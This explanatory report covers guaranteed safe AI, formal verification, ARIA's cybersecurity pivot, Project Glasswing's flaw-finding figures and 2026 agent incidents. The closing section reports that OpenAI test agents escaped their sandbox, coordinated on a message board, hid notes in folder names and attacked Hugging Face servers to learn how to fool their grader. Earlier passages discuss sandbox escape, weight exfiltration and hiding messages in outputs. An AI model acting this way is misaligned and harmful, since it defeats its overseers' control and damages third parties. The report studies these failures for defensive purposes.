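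Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, is optimistic about certificates of this sort in which *V* is itself a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she wrote that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", whereas an AI system could learn a suitable *V* and a small checker could confirm it. The checker still has to confirm the conditions in every possible state, which requires verifying the network that computes *V*, so this approach only helps if that network is much simpler than the controller.

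### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

The gatekeeper is one version of a broader approach, guaranteed safe AI, which 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark defined and defended in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). To show the weakness of testing, the paper points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can miss a failure, attackers will look for it harder than testers did, and a capable model may behave well because it recognises the test. The paper compares the situation to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade only after they had a better theory of why bridges stand up.

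Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by the safety each would provide. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have audited or, most ambitiously, a description proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. They rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and put the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8, where the verifier can at least bound how much of the possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Different parts of a system can be at different levels. For example, a car might have a rigorous model of its brakes and a rough one of pedestrians.

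Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is lacking. Second, every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. Third, the AI systems that would threaten humanity can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if the world is predictable enough for that, somebody can build an accurate model of it.

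This last answer is incomplete because a gatekeeper needs a model that people can check, and a system might predict the world well using billions of learned numbers that no human can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour.

They also supply a rule for how much a guarantee is worth when the model may be wrong. If the chance that it goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that somebody has proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

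$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given second, the rule gives a lower bound of 92% over a day of 86,400 seconds and practically zero over a year. These are lower bounds because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The decline over time explains why much of the later argument was about how long a guarantee can last.

### Two critics and a reply

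Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world itself. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain software faults but did not guarantee a successful landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

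Dickson thinks the problem is worse for the most important dangers, because they involve human bodies and minds. Dickson criticizes a proposal for a DNA-synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful, arguing that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a physical simulation of the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a body in enough detail to set up the simulation. Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money today, so if such proofs were practical, someone would already be selling them.

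Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software testing library with about a million users, came to similar conclusions in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The talk also argued that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem more than it solves it, since somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality, and might as well spend that time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds thought the DNA proposal demanded "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

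Hatfield-Dodds also doubts the fallback plan of replacing AI agents with AI-written, formally verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at, and that anyone can turn a tool that gives advice into an agent by writing a loop that carries the advice out. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification in the safety research portfolio and objects mainly to overclaiming.

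Ammann answered both critics in early 2025, before becoming director, with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's main argument is that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what it will be. The toy grid model works this way, since it allows for every surprise up to half a gigawatt and needs no data on which one will happen.

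Ammann applied the same idea to the virus. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a body. Ammann admits that this would also forbid some useful gene therapies. This check is a much smaller problem than Dickson's, but researchers would still need reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it wouldn't cover DNA that codes for a toxin.

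Dickson expected any real-world guarantee to hold only for short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be true but thinks short guarantees are enough if a backup can always take over. The verifier then only has to show that, a couple of steps ahead, the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover it. The grid gatekeeper works this way. The approach requires a safe fallback, which a battery controller has but an agent halfway through negotiating a contract may not.

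A very capable AI system might hide something in a solution that passes every check, such as a message to another AI system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a unique solution, so Ammann would also accept limiting the system's choice. If 1,024 battery schedules pass the checks, the system can hide at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits each time it picks one.

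The two sides partly agree. Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety for a chatbot looks intractable, and that the approach suits fields with settled science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds accept that verifying software works. They disagree about the cases in between, where software controls physical equipment, and about whether AI will make these much easier to model. Dickson expects AI to help much more with finding proofs than with writing models and specifications, which Dickson considers harder. Researchers had not settled this by mid-2025, when *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety as a research area but described models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

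Ammann's concession matters for AI accidents because many of the AI systems people now worry about are general-purpose agents that work through language, software and other people's accounts. A gatekeeper for such an agent would need a model of nearly everything the agent might affect. In the near term, guaranteed safe AI could protect the grid from an agent more easily than it could make the agent safe.

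### What engineers can prove today

The verified operating-system kernel seL4, which Russell and colleagues cited in 2015, remains the best evidence that large proofs are possible and of how much work they take. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. *AI for Program Reasoning* gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof written by hand. The two person-year figures may count different parts of the work. At ARIA's rate, one person verifies about 340 lines a year, and a program of a million lines would take some 2,900 person-years. The actual total would probably be higher, since ARIA notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with size. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

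These proofs have held up against attackers. DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, built verified control software for vehicles. In a 2015 test on an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird, hired hackers started with control of one part of the onboard computer and still couldn't reach the flight controls. They also failed against a manned helicopter, as Ammann recounts in the letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A failed attack is limited evidence, like any test, but here it adds to the support a proof already provides.

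HACMS worked because its engineers chose to verify the parts that kept the vehicle under control and isolate the rest, so an intruder in an unverified part could not move beyond it. Such proofs do not cover stolen passwords, careless configuration, tampered components or physical attacks such as reading a chip's secrets from its power use. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that exploit misbehaving code, so even if all software were verified, other defences would be needed against most of the damage.

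Proofs about neural networks are a long way behind. Most networks contain many simple units, each of which computes max(0, *z*) for some weighted sum *z* of its inputs. To prove that a network behaves well for every input in some range, a verifier can calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer. This is fast but overestimates the range. For example, if a unit computes max(0, *a* − *b*) and both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, the calculated output range is 0 to 1, even if *a* and *b* are always equal and the output is therefore always 0. These errors accumulate across layers until the range is too wide to rule anything out. The exact alternative is to treat each unit as either on or off and work through the combinations, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰.

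In 2017 a team at Stanford University, including Clark Barrett, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, found a way to skip most of the combinations. They proved properties of prototype networks, each with 300 units, that advise drones on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network's score for "no manoeuvre needed" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The best tools now handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but the property they prove is nearly always a modest one, robustness to tiny changes in one particular image. Nobody has proved anything of practical use about the overall behaviour of a leading language model, which has far more weights and, for most of what people care about, no written specification.

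There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to find yes-or-no values for a list of variables that satisfy every one of a set of conditions. Each condition names three variables and the value it wants from each, and one match is enough. Anyone can turn such a problem into a neural network. Let each input *x* lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and for each condition let *a*, *b* and *c* be *x* where the condition wants a yes and 1 − *x* where it wants a no. The network computes

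$$y = \sum_{\text{conditions}} \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c) \;+\; \sum_{\text{variables}} \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right)$$

The second sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. In that case, the first sum is zero only if every condition has a match. (Two standard units are enough to compute the absolute value.) The output can therefore reach zero only if the logic problem has a solution, so proving that it always stays above zero means proving that no solution exists. Deciding whether any input can break a requirement like this is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

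Until October 2026, most computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Given the construction above, this implied that the worst cases of network verification also take exponential time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponential lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support. The refutation doesn't make verification easy, because verification is still NP-complete and nobody knows whether such problems have fast solutions. It doesn't directly supply a better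 tool either. Worst cases were already a poor guide to the networks people train, and the loose bounds and missing specifications were always more pressing problems for engineers.

The biggest recent change is that proofs about ordinary software take less work to produce. A 2025 benchmark tested whether AI models could write a program and a proof of its correctness from a specification alone. Across 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean usually requires more of it to be written out. Most of the tasks were small functions, far simpler than an operating system, but models have since become much better at mathematics and programming.

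In early 2026 the team behind Lean tried something more realistic. Ammann reports that they used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and to prove that

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(f)) = f \quad \text{for every file } f$$

This is real software, and the theorem covers every possible file. But a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it, would satisfy the same theorem. A person still has to notice what the specification leaves out and decide what else to require.

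### Why ARIA changed course

By late 2025 Dalrymple thought AI was improving too quickly for the original plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that the programme would probably choose none of the applicants for its £18 million machine-learning award. This was shortly before applications closed. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" They did, and moved the money to tooling.

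Dalrymple reasoned that frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. This is a neglectedness argument. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are going to train models that write proofs, giving a non-profit £18 million to do the same would add very little, whereas the companies have less reason to build an open mathematical language for world models or tools for auditing specifications. The argument is strongest for finding proofs and weaker for building world models, where Dickson had expected AI to help least and commercial demand is less obvious. ARIA's enlarged tooling budget partly covers this risk by funding software that helps people write models and look for gaps in them.

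ARIA also cancelled the next phase of applications in grids, supply chains and other physical systems, though existing projects could finish. The original plan had assumed that companies might not release dangerous AI models openly, but ARIA said rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose operators choose to use one, and anyone who downloads a powerful model can leave it off. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead concentrate on making society harder to damage, starting with cybersecurity.

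AI models were by then finding flaws in widely used software faster than people could fix them, which made securing software look urgent. ARIA also had a good technical reason to focus on it, because code that receives signals over a wire can do only a limited set of things, so a world model for it is far easier to write than one for a city. ARIA argues that attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one flaw while defenders must find them all, and that a proof reverses this by removing a whole class of flaws at once. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive, had led HACMS at DARPA, the best precedent for this work, so she knew it first-hand and was unlikely to be sceptical of it.

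The cybersecurity call opened in May 2026 with £20 million. Teams of two to four people work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building a component and proving its key security properties. An independent red team that has seen all their work then spends a week trying to break it, and the teams use the last week to study the results and choose a harder target. The red team is worth funding because it can find attacks that the specification or its assumptions left out, which a proof checker will not. ARIA eventually backed eight projects with £22 million, well over a third of the programme's budget. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to software for containing AI agents.

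Power grids are still on ARIA's list, but in a different role. In November 2025, Dalrymple's favourite first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that grids and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires. It is far easier to prove properties of a firewall than of a controller that balances supply and demand, but the firewall would not stop the controller from making a mistake.

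The change therefore altered which failures the money is meant to prevent. Most of the new cybersecurity work applies formal verification to security engineering, and much of it will prevent misuse by stopping attackers who intend harm. Its clearest contribution to preventing accidents is the work on containing agents. Verified isolation would limit what a misbehaving agent could reach, and nobody would have to specify good behaviour for it. HACMS similarly confined intruders to the unimportant parts of a helicopter's computer.

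The programme also needs alignment research to succeed to some degree. Ammann lists as an open question how far people can rely on AI systems to help with formal methods, which depends on how aligned and reliable those systems stay through 2030. Although a proof checker will reject a false proof from a deceptive model, it will accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement, and ARIA expects AI systems to help draft the requirements. Part of the tooling budget therefore goes to helping people audit specifications, for instance by showing them surprising cases that a draft would allow.

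## Project Glasswing and what more security work achieves

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of the trend that drew ARIA to cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations an unreleased model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The project's figures help in judging what additional security work achieves. But Glasswing mainly protects against deliberate attackers, so its link to accidents needs explaining first.

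### How security engineering prevents accidents

Security engineers can make accidents less harmful without making them rarer. As a rough model,

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{failure}) \times \text{harm within the system's reach}$$

Suppose an agent goes wrong on one day in 1,000 and, when it does, wipes every database it can open. If it holds the passwords to 40 databases worth $50,000 each, the expected loss is $2,000 a day. If it holds only one password, the expected loss is $50 a day. Alignment researchers would have to make the agent fail 40 times less often to achieve the same reduction, whereas a security engineer can restrict its access without knowing why it fails. However, the agent then can't do any job that involves the other 39 databases.

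The limit holds only if the software enforcing it works. Developers usually confine an agent in a sandbox on an ordinary operating system, so a flaw in that system can let the agent out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of the project, combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Linux's developers have since fixed those flaws, but a misbehaving agent with the same skill could have used them to escape its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and breached another company, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Repairing common software therefore makes it harder for agents to escape, even when the people paying for the repairs want to keep out human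 intruders.

Protecting model weights mainly prevents misuse, but it can also help prevent accidents. A thief might cause an accident by running the model without its monitoring, and the controls that stop a thief would also stop a model from copying itself to a machine its developers don't control. One such control is a cap on outgoing data. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and no connection can send more than 10 megabits a second, copying them over one connection takes about 18 days, which gives defenders time to notice.

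*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, provides the usual measure for this work. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
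| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, at top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought that no AI company could reach level 5 in 2024 and that doing so would take years and government help. The leading developers' public commitments are mostly around level 3. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company, so it may have fallen slightly short of level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. That recommendation is becoming relevant, given METR's November conclusions about Anthropic's models.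 Outsiders can do little to check which level a company has reached, and companies have a fair reason not to publish the details.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from its general ability to write and reason about code. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

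Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and some might release theirs without safeguards, so it kept Mythos Preview off the market and gave defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

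In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. By October Anthropic had made Glasswing part of a programme with three tiers of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the tier with the fewest restrictions is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

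The tiers are themselves a security measure, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test that gives some idea of how strict they are. On 50 simulated attack tasks, safeguards on one of the company's models blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for the lowest tier and none for the middle tier. For the middle tier, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Beyond the first tier, protection against misuse therefore depends almost entirely on how well users are vetted.

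### Was the model such a large advance?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished between finding a flaw and building something that exploits it, which Anthropic's announcement had treated as one skill.

To measure exploitation, the researchers combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up, especially on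 simulated multi-stage attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The model may not explain all of this rise, because Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free searching, and earlier models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The best check on this is curl, a data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

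Curl is a single, heavily audited program, and most software is nothing like it. Still, if Epoch AI is right, much of what Glasswing achieved in its first months came from paying for a search that defenders could already have funded.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Anthropic reported in its first update, in May, that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, it put the total for April to July at at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It didn't explain how it reached that multiple, and outsiders can't inspect flaws that companies repair privately.

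They can inspect Anthropic's own search of open-source software, because the company publishes a dashboard and a ledger of findings. These are the figures for 2 November 2026, most of them compiled in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026):

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
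| Followed by a patch | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 |

(Anthropic sent many reports without an outside check, at the maintainers' request, so each row isn't strictly a part of the one above.)

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, sharply criticized the last row. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. A further 4,866 findings in the ledger had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what they received.

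The 4% figure is too low. Anthropic's dashboard counts patches whether or not the maintainer answered the report, and its 629 patches would be about 12%. Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company itself logged twice, but VulnCheck took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Nearly two thirds of the entries that VulnCheck counted as public had appeared since September, so many maintainers were still within the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before disclosure. But 12% is still low, and none of this explains why the older entries gained so few fixes.

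Work passes through several stages before anyone is safer, and the slowest of them sets the pace:

$$\text{flaws closed per month} = \min(\text{found},\ \text{checked},\ \text{fixed},\ \text{installed})$$

Anthropic's totals for the seven months since launch average about 5,400 possible flaws found, 900 checked by outside firms and 90 patched per month. Finding twice as many flaws would not increase the number patched. More effort spent finding flaws in volunteer-maintained software would therefore achieve very little, although a longer list does help maintainers pick the worst flaws first.

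That benefit depends on the list being reliable. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about 17%, and Anthropic's definition of a confirmed finding includes ones that the maintainers decided not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 of the company's reports later in the year. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were still awaiting a verdict. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When Anthropic sends unchecked reports in bulk, volunteers usually have to check them.

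Companies fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws using an older public model, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then. Anthropic says much of the difference is because a company can order its staff to fix what the model finds.

### A hundred thousand flaws

Software makers and researchers record publicly known flaws under a numbering system called CVE. On 13 November 2026 VulnCheck's count for the year reached 100,222, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A separate count gave 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. Part of the rise comes from old flaws, which two organisations that issue CVE numbers had been adding to the record, according to Help Net Security's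 *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The 66,000 was a full-year forecast made in June, and the actual total passed it months before the end of the year.

The share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones by mid-November. Attackers exploited a similar share of the flaws found with AI, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). By November, they had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic.

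These low rates are hard to interpret. VulnCheck reads them as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but flaws that defenders find and repair first, as Glasswing intended, also never appear in its catalogue of exploited flaws. Even if the percentage holds steady at 1.4%, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's catalogue gained nearly 500 entries from January to June. If the November total was counted the same way, it gained about 860 in the following four and a half months, more than double the monthly rate. Some of that increase may come from VulnCheck looking harder. The US government's own catalogue showed no rise as late as July.

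Attackers have also become quicker. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. When VulnCheck published flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigeration, the company's decoy systems recorded the first attempt to use them 1 hour and 40 minutes later. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for that device in March, so finding the flaws helped only the shops that could take the device off the open internet or replace it.

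### What the attackers of autumn 2026 used

Finding and fixing software flaws matters less if attackers don't need them. In late November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers had paired tools designed for testing a company's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones (Folha de Pernambuco, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, 2026). Some organisations lost services and others suffered break-ins.

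The centre judged that only the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks were new. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used weaknesses that organisations had let build up over years, such as easily guessed passwords on systems open to the internet, rather than newly discovered flaws or known but unpatched ones. Glasswing would not have prevented these break-ins, because there was no bug for a software maker to fix.

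The centre's annual report, published earlier in November, is consistent with this. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The NCSC recommends the long-established measures of installing updates, limiting administrator access and keeping backups. Adoption is growing, but slowly given that the problem is accelerating. Certifications under Cyber Essentials, the government's basic scheme, rose by almost 20% in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

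So in the attacks the centre saw, progress was limited by how widely known good practice had been adopted. This may not hold for all attacks, because the centre learns mainly about incidents that victims notice and report, which would under-represent patient state attackers. Attackers also take the easiest way in, so if organisations closed the easy routes, undiscovered flaws would become more valuable to them. Work on finding flaws is partly a precaution against that.

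The same limit probably applies to accidents with agents. Security staff have long advised giving human employees their own accounts, with access only to what their work requires. Doing the same for agents requires no new discovery, but people skip it because it takes effort to set up and makes the agent less useful, as in the example of the 39 databases.

### What companies and governments leave unfunded

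Much of this work pays for itself. Software makers lose customers if they leave flaws in their products, so they will pay to find and fix them. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, against 309 a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, against 11 in the equivalent update a year before, and its own staff and tools had found 401 of them. Governments also have strong reasons to fund this work. Attacks cost British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, and a single attack in 2025 directly cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million. In October the British government announced £130 million for cyber-defence, with £60 million for a national system of automated defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to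 ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

A $10 million donation to cybersecurity in general would therefore hardly change the total. The neglected parts are those where the harm falls mostly on people who can't do the work themselves.

Open-source maintenance is the clearest of these. Thousands of companies depend on a library like curl, and each can leave its upkeep to the others. Anthropic initially donated $4 million and offered 25 times as much in credits. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in August, but The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes this as credits too. Credits can help a maintainer draft a patch, but they don't pay for the time of someone who knows the code. That time may be surprisingly cheap. If checking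 and fixing a report took three days at $700 a day, all 5,087 reports would cost about $11 million. The harder problem is that for many projects only a few people in the world could do the work, and more funding wouldn't quickly increase their number.

Equipment that its maker no longer supports has a similar gap, and so does the growing number of small programs that AI assistants write for a single use. Help Net Security points out that flaws in those programs are never listed in a public register, so the yearly totals miss them.

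The security gaps that matter most for AI accidents are inside the AI companies. Commercial incentives will probably lead them to protect model weights to about level 3, and levels 4 and 5 cost far more. RAND's researchers expected that governments would have to help, but the British money goes to defending infrastructure and the economy, and the AI companies with the most valuable weights are mostly American. Work on containing the companies' own agents has even less support. The security industry sells protection against outsiders, and vendors have only recently begun to see customers who might need protection from a program they installed and gave passwords to.

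## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, which is probably the best documented accident that AI agents have caused. It prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records for similar cases, and both found some.

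In terms of the φ–ψ theorem, an agent may cause an accident because its developers trained or told it to do something other than what they wanted (a wrong ψ), or because someone had a false belief about its environment (a false φ). It may also get past a barrier that security engineers built to confine it. Several of the 2026 incidents involved more than one of these failures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

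The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must find a way to break into a piece of software and prove it by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet.

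The agents left messages for each other on the server, then used previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

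OpenAI wanted the agents to find flaws in the software it gave them, but many of them looked for the answers instead. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within four hours the agents had a method that produced the flag for any task, but they kept going for days because some had read the test's published paper, which describes a second check on how an agent got the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. The most common reason agents joined the attack was to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it, but the attack did not improve their scores.

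OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Suppose a grader pays 1 for a correct answer and *s* for honestly reporting that a task can't be done. If it catches cheating with probability *q* and then charges a penalty *c*, cheating on an impossible task pays better than stopping whenever

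$$(1 - q) - qc > s$$

If the grader never looks for cheating (*q* = 0) and gives no reward for stopping (*s* = 0), an agent always gets more reward by cheating than by stopping. OpenAI is now extending its use of graders that examine how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping safely. If the penalty for being caught, *c*, is 1 and *s* is 0.3, stopping earns more than cheating once the grader catches more than 35% of cheating. But unless the grader can tell hard tasks from impossible ones, an agent would also get more reward by giving up on a hard task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. That would make agents less useful, because much of their usefulness comes from persistence.

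The barrier failed repeatedly. After agents overloaded the package server on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again through a different flaw. Formal verification is well suited to this problem, though the specification would have been easy to get wrong. When OpenAI cleared away the agents' notes, the agents started leaving messages in folder names, which a rule about the contents of files would have allowed. OpenAI eventually chose a simpler solution and removed the server from the agents' environment.

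The number of agents also mattered. If *m* agents try to get out and each has an independent chance *p* of finding a way, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

With 700 agents and a *p* of one in 1,000, this is about 50%, and the message board meant that one agent's discovery was available to all of them. Alignment work lowers *m* and security work lowers *p*. Dividing either by 100 would reduce the chance to 0.7%. (Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so their chances aren't really independent.)

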